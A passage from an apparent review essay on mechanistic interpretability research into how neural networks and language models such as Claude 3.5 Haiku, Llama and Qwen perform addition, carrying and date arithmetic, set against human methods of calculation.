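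In their account, each circle supplies a clue of this kind. The neurons tuned to a circle respond to a group of neighboring candidates on it, and the groups from different circles all include the right answer. The match with the theorem is approximate, because a prime modulus such as 59 doesn't divide into smaller ones and the groups have blurred edges. McCracken and colleagues predicted that a network needs only a few circles, with the number growing like the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. When the modulus was 66, which does divide into smaller numbers, the networks tended to use circles that gave exact groups.

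The clock and the pizza still differ. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits can carry out their algorithm, just as programmers can use different data structures to implement a standard method for searching a set of connected points. The disagreement is then largely about the level of description, like the question of whether two people who add the same numbers from opposite ends use the same method. The shared algorithm predicts how many circles a network will need, but only the more detailed description predicts that a pizza network will have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

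A stronger reply is that the more detailed difference doesn't exist. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In each, they took all the neurons tuned to one circle and plotted their combined input for every pair of numbers. The clock method should put these points on the rim of a circle, while the pizza method should spread them over a disc. Both networks produced a disc. Neurons in the supposed clock network also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza method. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

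The same study did find a different arrangement in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. These networks' points formed the surface of a doughnut in four dimensions, which becomes the disc when flattened in a particular way. So training can produce more than one geometry, even if the original pair of networks is a poor example of this. Zhong and colleagues also found that their networks' scores depended on distance to very different degrees, which still needs an explanation. Those measurements fit the two formulas, but they are weaker evidence about the networks' internal steps.

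*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) examines whether developers can choose the solution that a network learns. The researchers trained networks on addition modulo 31 with many different learning rules, the procedures that turn a network's errors into changes to its weights. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same circle-based algorithm, though the number of neurons that carried it out varied with the rule. The researchers checked for the pizza alternative and did not find it.

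Under a standard training rule, some neurons receive much larger corrections than others. Training also shrinks all weights a little at each step, so neurons with small corrections gradually fade. About 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer effectively remained in use. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the corrections to be the same size for every neuron, without changing their direction. This raised the number of neurons in use to about 254, but accuracy on new questions fell by about two percentage points.

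The two kinds of network shared an algorithm but differed in how many neurons they could lose and how quickly they learned a new task. Starting with the neurons that had the smallest outgoing weights, the researchers could remove 62% from the concentrated network before its accuracy fell below 90%, compared with 20% from the spread-out network. The concentrated network also learned subtraction in 640 passes through the training data, largely because it could use its idle neurons. The spread-out network needed 1,540 passes, and a network with no previous training needed 1,410.

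### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks whose internal organisation differs much more visibly. Each network draws a single picture, a skull. Given a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, the network outputs the pixel's colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, so two networks that draw the same picture meet even Dawson's strict standard for weak equivalence.

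One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw fifteen pictures and chose the parents of the next generation. Software then made small changes to the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. The site had no target picture, and one line of descent happened to lead to a picture of a skull.

To make the other network, the researchers first rewrote the evolved one in standard layers without changing what it computed. They kept this layout, replaced the weights with random numbers and trained them by stochastic gradient descent, the same general kind of training that produces language models, until the network reproduced the skull. The two networks produce effectively identical pictures.

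Each neuron's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, so the researchers could look at every intermediate step. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's neurons showed disordered patterns with no symmetry until the output layer, so it had apparently learned the two halves of the face separately.

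Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. The picture usually still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. The published examples are a selection, but the researchers describe them as representative and released the full set. To check whether the contrast depended on changing single weights, they also changed many weights together in random directions, and found the same contrast.

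Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because one idea, the symmetry of a face, is split into separate pieces, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. This organisation doesn't change the skull the network already draws, but it could affect learning. Learning changes the network's weights, and a network in which small weight changes produce other plausible faces has a better starting point for drawing a new one.

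It is doubtful how far this result applies to language models. The trained network had to draw only one picture, so its task didn't reward treating symmetry as a general fact about faces. The same regularities recur across the vast number of texts a language model is trained on, so reusing what it has learned is more useful. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain and their analogy imperfect. They suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether it would discover the skulls' shared symmetry, but don't claim to know the result.

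The evolved network is also an unusual comparison, because people chose its ancestors. Symmetry appeared in those ancestors long before anything like a skull, and Kumar and colleagues think that people tend to favour such regularities. In an earlier experiment, researchers ran the same evolutionary software without human breeders, using Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, and the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. Some of the evolved network's human-looking organisation may therefore come from human selection.

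For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on uneven behaviour as evidence. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as nine things in all three trials. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten each time. They take this as clear evidence that the model used separate procedures for stationery and for birds. But a model with a single addition procedure would make the same mistake if it represented one of the bird counts badly before adding. An interchange intervention could distinguish between these explanations by copying the activity that represents a count of pens into the question about ducks. GPT-4 does not make this mistake, which could mean either that it has one general procedure or that it has enough separate ones.

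### One network, many circuits

A single network may also contain several ways of doing a task. Researchers usually look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that carry out the task. They switch off as many connections as they can while keeping the model's answers right, and then describe what is left as "the" circuit. Calling it "the" circuit makes sense only if different searches find much the same one.

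Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found that a model can often produce the same outputs through different circuits, which are sets of connections that can do a task on their own. They used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and the same task as Sutter and colleagues, working out that John gave the drink to Mary. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and each gave the right name every time with all the other connections switched off. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both.

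The penalty is only part of the explanation. Twenty searches without it, from different random starting points, found circuits that had just 20 connections in common. Another search method found different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it examined attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, and a third did so when they replaced John and Mary with other names.

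Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible circuits. Each connection contributes a little to the score of each name, and a model has so many connections that many different selections add up to almost the same total. If the right name leads by a safe margin, small differences in the total don't change the answer. Assuming that the contributions roughly add up, they prove that such alternatives exist. On this view, a circuit that researchers publish as the mechanism for a task is one of many that would have passed the same tests, so comparing its particular parts with a human procedure means little.

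The model may still use only one method, since different sets of connections can each carry out the same method. Some of Chen and colleagues' own results suggest that the two circuits have a common element. When they removed the first circuit, the model picked the right name only 46% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. Yet the remaining connections included more than nine-tenths of the second circuit, which had worked perfectly by itself. Either the few connections shared by both circuits were important, or connections outside the second circuit interfered with it.

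Across twenty searches with the penalty, every circuit included the same eleven connections, which alone gave more than 90% accuracy. Three of them, which form a path from the input through one feed-forward network and one attention head to the output, gave 86.7%. When the researchers banned these three connections, new searches failed on the task as a whole. The searches succeeded again once the researchers split the task into its two sentence patterns, according to which name comes first, and searched for each separately. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single connection is indispensable, although the results also suggest that GPT-2 has a main route.

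*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether different circuits do different things. Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers, so they are less opposed than their titles suggest. In the copying task, a model reads a series of unrelated words, reaches a repeat of its beginning, and has to produce the word that came next the first time. The researchers used words at four frequency levels, from rare to very common, plus a mixture. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

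In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits for rare and common words came from the search used to find them. Two circuits from different word-frequency levels shared about 37% of their connections, and two from the same level shared only about 39%.

The main test concerned connections that appeared at only one frequency level. The researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found at only one level, such as rare words, and measured how much accuracy improved. If the added connections were specialised for rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on words at their own frequency level and by 73 points on words at other levels, so 97% of the benefit carried over. In the smallest model, 81% carried over. These percentages describe the added connections,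 not whole circuits.

The circuits also shared a substantial core. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. Connections found in all five recovered much less, only 14% in the largest model. Interchange interventions supported the same conclusion. When the researchers copied the residual stream from a run on words of one frequency into a run on words of another, the model produced the word corresponding to the copied activity at least 94% of the time, again except in the smallest model.

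To check that their analysis could detect different circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the text after one cue, and to ignore the text and give a memorised answer after another. The analysis found that these networks used different circuits, with different functions, for the two rules. An inability to detect such differences therefore probably doesn't explain why it found none for word frequency. However, that result comes from a simple task, with a smaller repetition on subject–verb agreement, and the analysis could miss specialisation inside individual components.

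A different list of parts is therefore not enough to show a different method. Researchers need to test whether one set of parts can do the other's work and whether their internal activity is interchangeable. The results also depend on what counts as part of a circuit. If researchers keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, not just those the search selected, the strict core of the largest model gains 85 percentage points of accuracy and appears almost complete.

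*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined six tasks, including addition and science questions, in small models with two to four billion parameters. It used two methods to search for circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a task, and measured their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. At this level of detail, the choice of search method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

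This seems to be because these circuits consisted largely of whole feed-forward networks, which contribute to almost everything a model does. With the same method, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as removing the task's own circuit, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, and removing them mainly hurt the task they came from. But they varied from question to question, and the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. So a list of large components may not distinguish adding from answering a science question, and a list of neurons may change from one sum to the next.

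## How do language models work out sums and dates?

Researchers can trace how a model gets from one particular question to its answer, instead of looking for one circuit for a whole task. A team at Anthropic did this for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Their *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku used two pathways in parallel, one estimating the size of the sum and the other finding its last digit, rather than recalling a memorised answer or adding the units and carrying, as schools teach.

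### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The rough pathway starts with features that respond to numbers of about the right size. They activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The exact pathway starts with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9. They activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the pathways favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

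Neither pathway carries the one. In the column method, 6 + 9 makes 15, and a person has to carry the 1 to the tens column or the answer comes out as 85. In Haiku, the size estimate already excludes 85.

The feature for the endings 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorised addition table. The researchers give a mathematical reason why the model needs such entries. A feature is active when its total input is positive, and in a single step that total can only be an amount that depends on the first number plus an amount that depends on the second. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which make 5. Its combined input for these two sums is the same as for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same numbers in the same places. That combined input is positive, so the feature must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which don't make 5. No feature can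 therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model has to detect particular combinations first and then group them by their results.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activity of chosen features in the model. When they suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which is still in the nineties but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for 9 should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91, so the explanation of 98 may be partly luck. There is better evidence that the two pathways are separate. Suppressing the rough features for the two numbers did not affect the last-digit pathway, and suppressing the feature for 6 and 9 together spread the model's answers over about five neighbouring numbers.

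The same feature was active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 can be worked out as 1959 + 36, which is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995. Haiku had evidently learned a general component for adding, which it also used on dates.

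The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, so the question had not made the model switch to the column method. Haiku's account is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 with the 9, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

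### Narrow rules, circles and digits

Haiku's weights are private, so most other work on addition uses open models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four of them, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. They found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, where feed-forward networks in the middle and late layers produce the answer. In the smaller Llama, probes could not reliably read the answer anywhere before layer 16 of 32.

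The researchers then looked at individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when both numbers are odd, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each rule raises the scores of many wrong answers too, but 158 is the only number whose score is raised by all the rules that apply. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to such rules and called the collection a "bag of heuristics". They concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

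Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in the same kind of model. They studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In each, the internal activity for a number combined a position on a line with positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and one circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the full pattern a generalised helix. For a number *a*, it consists of *a* itself and two coordinates for each circle:

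cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

That makes nine values in all. They propose that the models add by the clock method, turning each circle by the right amount. For 36 + 59 the circles would give:

| Circle repeats every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What this says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
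| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is 95, or 195, and so on |

As in the small networks, the extra circles help separate neighbouring numbers, which are only 3.6° apart on the circle of 100 but on opposite sides of the circle of two.

To test whether a model uses this pattern, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum and replaced its activity for the first number with an artificial helix for a different number. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, this raised the score of the new right answer by 7.2 points. Copying the real activity for the different number raised it by 8.3, and a general statistical summary of the activity, which has nine values like the helix, raised it by 6.1. So the helix captures most of what the model uses to add. It captures less of what the model uses to multiply by 1.5, divide by 5 and drop the remainder, or solve a simple equation, and the statistical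 summary did better on those tasks.

The evidence for the clock method itself is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark rely largely on finding that the model represents the sum as a helix at the last position, but a model that used the pizza method or many narrow rules could also represent it this way.

The helix and the narrow rules may be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that takes input only from the circle of five would respond to results with a certain remainder after division by 5, which is one of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues list. Haiku's two pathways also fit the helix, since the circle of ten gives the last digit, and the line and the circle of 100 give the size. But some of Haiku's features respond to sums that begin with particular digits, and circles do not describe these features well.

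Models don't need circles to add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found Fourier features for numbers across many language models. In models trained from scratch on addition alone, however, whether these features appeared depended on how the software split numbers into tokens. When each number was a single token, the representation varied with the training procedure. The circles in large models may therefore come more from how numbers appear in text than from any requirement of arithmetic.

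A third account is closer to what schools teach. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They identified neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column, then ran interchange interventions on each group. In one example, they ran a model on 347 + 231, which makes 578, but replaced the units group's activity with its activity from 261 + 512, which makes 773. If the group handles only the units, the model should answer 573, with just the last digit changed.

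In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed in exactly the predicted way in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. When a swap changed the model's preferences, the change mostly favoured the predicted answer over other mixtures of the two results, so the digit groups are fairly specific. They are also very large, together containing on average about 60% of the smaller model's neurons in each layer examined.

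That figure is hard to compare with the 1.5% of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues needed, because they selected neurons that strongly affect the answer, while Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons that respond to a column's digits. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the neurons that follow narrow rules are parts of these digit groups. In a small sample, they found a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group and one for even results in the units group. If this holds generally, the neurons are more organized than the phrase "bag of heuristics" implies.

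The main experiments used only sums without a carry. A model can always get these right by treating each column separately. A carry makes one column depend on another, so sums with carries are needed to test whether a model adds the way pupils learn to.

### Do models carry the one?

Baeumel and colleagues tested this with another swap. They ran the model on 347 + 231 again, but this time copied in the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. If the units group also sent a carry to the tens, the answer should change from 578 to 582. The model favoured 572, which has the new units digit but the old tens digit. So whatever handles carries in ordinary sums seems to lie outside the units group.

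In Haiku, the size estimate allows for the carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found something similar in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when it added three ten-digit numbers. Unlike a pupil who adds from the right, Qwen writes its answer from left to right, so it has to allow for a carry before it reaches the columns that produce it.

Wen and colleagues describe the carry into a column as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential. It is the total of each column to the right, divided by 10 for the nearest, by 100 for the next, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is therefore

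14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

The true carry is the whole-number part, 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so with the carry the answer begins with 6, and the full sum is 651.

When the researchers mapped the activity in the model's last layer, cases with similar potentials lay close together, even if their true carries were different. They propose that the model estimates the potential with some error and then, in effect, rounds down. A potential of 0.98 requires a carry of 0 and one of 1.02 requires a carry of 1, so a small error in the estimate can make the digit wrong by one. The model's mistakes fit this proposal, since many were off by one and mistakes were more common when the potential was close to a whole number. Pupils also forget to carry, but they are no more likely to do so when a column adds up to 10 than when it adds up to 15.

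This evidence comes mainly from probes and maps of the activity, which don't show that the model uses the quantity they detect. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) examined three successive training stages of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of up to six digits. Probes could read the carries from the model's activity with similar accuracy at the first and last stages. Dalton then tried to change a carry from 0 to 1, or the reverse, using 64 pairs of problems in which this should alter one digit of the answer. Swapping activity located by distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases at the first stage and 12.5% at the last. Copying activity directly from the other problem never produced it. The swaps may have missed the right place, or the model may not use a separate carry.

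The carries that Olmo writes down seem to matter more. Dalton let the model work through each sum in text and then prevented later steps from reading particular lines. Blocking the lines that applied a carry changed what followed more after the later stages of training than after the first. All three versions also did better when Dalton gave them written working from the last stage. So a model without a usable internal carry may still add by columns when it writes them out, as people do on paper.

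Small transformers can learn to carry internally. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes one that learned five-digit addition, a task with 10 billion possible questions. The model adds each pair of digits, detects a carry from the column to the right, adds that carry and passes on a new one if necessary. The paper took this list of steps from the human method, so the resemblance is partly an assumption. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) presents a small multiplication model trained with a space before each digit of the answer. The model uses the position of the space to represent explicitly the carry into that digit. According to the paper, this does not conflict with the findings on large models, because ordinary text did not require those models to learn a systematic carry and they found other methods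 that were good enough.

### Six months after August

Questions about dates involve a different kind of carry, from December back to January. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, finds the month six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. This is a longer route than one might expect from earlier research, which had found that language models arrange the months on a circle in their internal activity, and the weekdays on another. Small networks solve modular addition by adding positions on circles, so a language model might have found the answer by going halfway round the circle of months.

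The model's mistakes already count against the circle. On a circle, four months after November is no harder than four months after January. But Llama nearly always answered correctly when the numbered sum stayed within the year, week or day, and often failed when it went past the end:

| Questions | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving forward by up to one full cycle | 82% | 92% | 97% |
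| Moving forward by up to two full cycles | 65% | 71% | 71% |
| As above, where the sum stays within the first cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| As above, where the sum goes past the first cycle | 55% | 65% | 61% |

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the month with the number. They could swap either one separately just before the feed-forward network in layer 18. When they copied the month from "six months after October" into a question about two months after April, the model output December, which is two months after October. Such swaps worked in more than 93% of test cases for months, weekdays and hours. Just after that network, they could no longer cleanly separate the month from the number, which suggests that the model had already combined them. Yet no circle for the resulting month appeared at this position in the text until layers 22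 to 25.

The researchers then swapped activity between date questions and ordinary sums. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 from layer 18 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, whatever the original question was. For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself. It worked at least 40% of the time for all three kinds of date question.

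The researchers also made swaps in the other direction. They copied Llama's activity from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model answered 14. Across the months questions, it gave the expected number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. A model that added on a circle of twelve could not have distinguished 14 from 2, because they are the same point on that circle. Yet when Llama's activity came from questions with sums of 9 and 21, which both lead to September, the model answered 9 for one and 21 for the other.

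The answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, may come from how the model works out sums about months. Those sums never reach 100, so the model may leave the hundreds unspecified, and nothing then rules out 114 in an ordinary sum.

These swaps also show where some of the model's mistakes come from. October is month 10, so the sum for "twenty months after October" is 10 + 20 = 30, which corresponds to June. When Llama answered a months question wrongly, copying its activity into an ordinary sum still produced the correct total in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month. Llama also does badly when asked for the remainder directly, as in "What is (18 + 12) mod 12?"

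### Twenty-eight shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. They chose neurons whose output went mainly into the part of the activity that held the sum. They used the same method to find neurons for months, weekdays and hours, and all but one, which was for hours, were among the 28 for ordinary addition.

Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. On questions that stayed within one cycle, accuracy fell from 81% to 37% for months and from 92% to 41% for weekdays. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86% on ordinary sums and 78% on months questions.

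Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the sum, repeating every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. These periods fit the decimal system rather than the 7-day week, 12-month year or 24-hour day, even when the question is about days, months or hours. For example, one neuron with a period of 10 responds in the same way to seven months after June (6 + 7 = 13), seven hours after six o'clock (6 + 7 = 13) and seventeen hours after four in the afternoon (16 + 17 = 33), because all three sums end in 3.

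Each neuron in this model multiplies two inputs. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one input that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. In one neuron, the first input is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is active when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. Their product therefore indicates that the sum is one more than a multiple of 5. Several such neurons together indicate the sum's position on the circle of five.

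Two other neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off only these two, the model gave more weight to the months just before and after the right one. The two neurons therefore help the model distinguish the right month from adjacent ones, as small circles do for sums in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account.

Feucht and colleagues tested the circles directly by training probes to find them in ordinary sums, then using the same directions to change the model's answers about dates. For example, four months after March is July, which has a sum of 7, so moving the activity to the position for 6 on every circle should make the model answer June. This worked well on average, but only when they made the new signal about ten times as strong as the original. They take this as a sign that the circles in layer 18 don't completely determine what later layers do. Steering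 also worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". A signal that strong can affect a model in ways that normal activity does not, so the swaps, which used activity from real questions, are better evidence of what Llama ordinarily does.

The weekday results are harder to explain. The researchers first numbered the days from Monday as 1, but swaps from weekday questions into ordinary sums gave numbers that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the week, although switching off the shared neurons clearly makes its answers worse.

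The method is also less reliable than the main results suggest. When the researchers asked for the month in which a pregnant woman would give birth, accuracy within one cycle fell to 19%. They studied only one model and only questions that move forward in time, and they did not work out how the model converts 14 to February. It might subtract 12, or it might have learned separately that 14 goes with February. The second possibility would help explain why accuracy falls from 68% for sums between 13 and 24 to 31% for larger ones, since the larger sums would rarely appear in text. But subtraction could also explain the drop, since a person who has to subtract 12 twice would make more mistakes too.

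### How people add and count months

In 1972 the psychologists Guy Groen and John Parkman found that six- and seven-year-olds adding single-digit numbers took about 0.4 seconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number, as if they started from the larger number and counted up. Adults took only about 0.02 seconds longer per unit, which is too fast for silent counting and suggests that they usually recalled the answer. In a 1996 study by Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues, adults reported recalling the answer to roughly seven in ten simple sums. For the rest they counted or changed the problem, for example by turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5.

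For 36 + 59, people have several methods besides carrying. They can add the tens and the units separately and then add the totals, 80 and 15. They can also add 50 to 36 to get 86 and then add 9, or add 60 and take away 1. Each method turns the problem into easier sums, which a person usually does one after another, keeping intermediate results in mind.

People also use size and parity, especially to check answers. When judging whether a printed sum is right, they reject answers that are far off more quickly than near misses. Lester Krueger and Elizabeth Hallford reported in 1984 that people also reject a wrong answer more quickly if it is odd when it should be even, or the reverse.

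Estimating and calculating exactly seem to be partly separate abilities in people. In a 1999 study, Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues taught new sums to people who spoke both Russian and English. Those who had learned exact answers in one language were slower in the other, while those who had learned to estimate were equally fast in both. Haiku's two pathways therefore have a loose human parallel. But the people in the study either calculated or estimated, depending on the task, and did not combine an estimate with a last digit to get an exact answer.

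How people work out dates depends partly on their language. An English speaker finding the month six months after August can recite the names from September, perhaps counting on fingers, and reach February without adding anything. In Mandarin, the name for August means "eighth month", and the weekdays from Monday to Saturday are numbered too. Kelly, Miller and colleagues compared speakers of the two languages in 1999 and found that English speakers tended to recite the names, while Chinese speakers tended to calculate and were generally faster.

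### Which parts are unlike anything people do?

In its main steps, Llama's method for months is an ordinary human one. It turns the month into a number, adds, and converts the total back to a month, much as a Mandarin speaker might and an English speaker can. The method is less like reciting the month names, since people who do that have no particular trouble passing December. Haiku also takes an ordinary human step when it uses a memorised result for 6 + 9.

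A person could combine an estimate with a last digit as Haiku does, but it would be unusual. Someone choosing between 85, 95 and 97 in a quiz might reason that the sum is a bit over 90 and has to end in 5. Doing this routinely seems foreign, since most people would solve such a sum by splitting or carrying, and so does estimating precisely enough for the method to work. An estimate off by more than 5 would often give the wrong tens digit.

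The graded carry in Qwen has no obvious counterpart in written addition, where a carry is always a whole number. A person adding from left to right might be unsure whether to expect a carry when the next column sums to 9, but can find out by checking the column after it. Qwen appears to depend instead on an estimate that gets less reliable near the boundary between carrying and not carrying.

The circles are the hardest part to match to human methods. People notice whether a number is even and what its last digit is, which correspond to the circles of 2 and 10. But no common human method also finds a sum's remainders after division by 5, 20 and 50 at the same time to distinguish the answer from nearby numbers. People who number the weekdays also would not choose 5 for Monday.

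Still, the circles describe how a model represents numbers, while psychologists' accounts of splitting, carrying and reciting describe steps that people can report. People can't report how their brains represent the 8 in 8 + 6, and that representation may be just as unfamiliar as the circles. The circles are therefore strong evidence that Llama's method differs from the methods people report, but weaker evidence that it differs from what happens in the brain when someone recalls 8 + 6.

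## When do language models take the steps a person would take?

Llama goes from August to 8, then to 14, and then to February, as a person might. Outside arithmetic, researchers have found other steps in models that resemble people's, as well as similar difficulties and mistakes. These resemblances are stronger evidence of a shared method when the task could be done in other ways.

### From Dallas to Austin

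Most people asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas would think of Texas and then of Austin. A model could skip Texas if it had learned that Austin follows questions of this kind. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches the answer and found both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin, but the Dallas features also favoured Austin directly.

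To test the longer route, the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas. The features for Texas weakened, those for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. The researchers then replaced the features for Texas with features for California, which they had found by tracing the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Haiku answered Sacramento instead of Austin, so the shortcut alone did not determine its answer.

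The swap doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features and sometimes had to activate them more strongly, notably when the replacement was not a US state. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a model's outputs generally come from many parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others. They compare a model to a jury that works in relays, with a new panel each day reading the notes left on the table and adding its own. Finding a sound argument among the notes doesn't settle what produced the jury's single verdict.

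A person can also have two routes to an answer, since someone who lives in Texas may recall Austin without any intermediate step. Queloz and Beckmann accept that the brain also does many things at once. They claim that a person's abilities, unlike a model's, occur together reliably enough for us to treat them as coming from a single understanding.

Going through Texas also saves storage, because many cities share a state. Suppose a system has to answer ten questions about the state containing any of 1,000 American cities. Storing every answer separately takes 10,000 entries, while storing each city's state and ten facts about each of the 50 states takes only 1,500. Limited storage therefore favours representing the state, even in a system that otherwise works very differently from a person.

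### Diagnoses and rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku a medical case. A 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked for one other symptom to check for, Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Its other leading candidate was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

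The case never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model. Their strongest input came from features for pregnancy, followed by features for blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which could also explain the pain, were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders. So the original suggestion depended on a diagnosis that the case didn't state.

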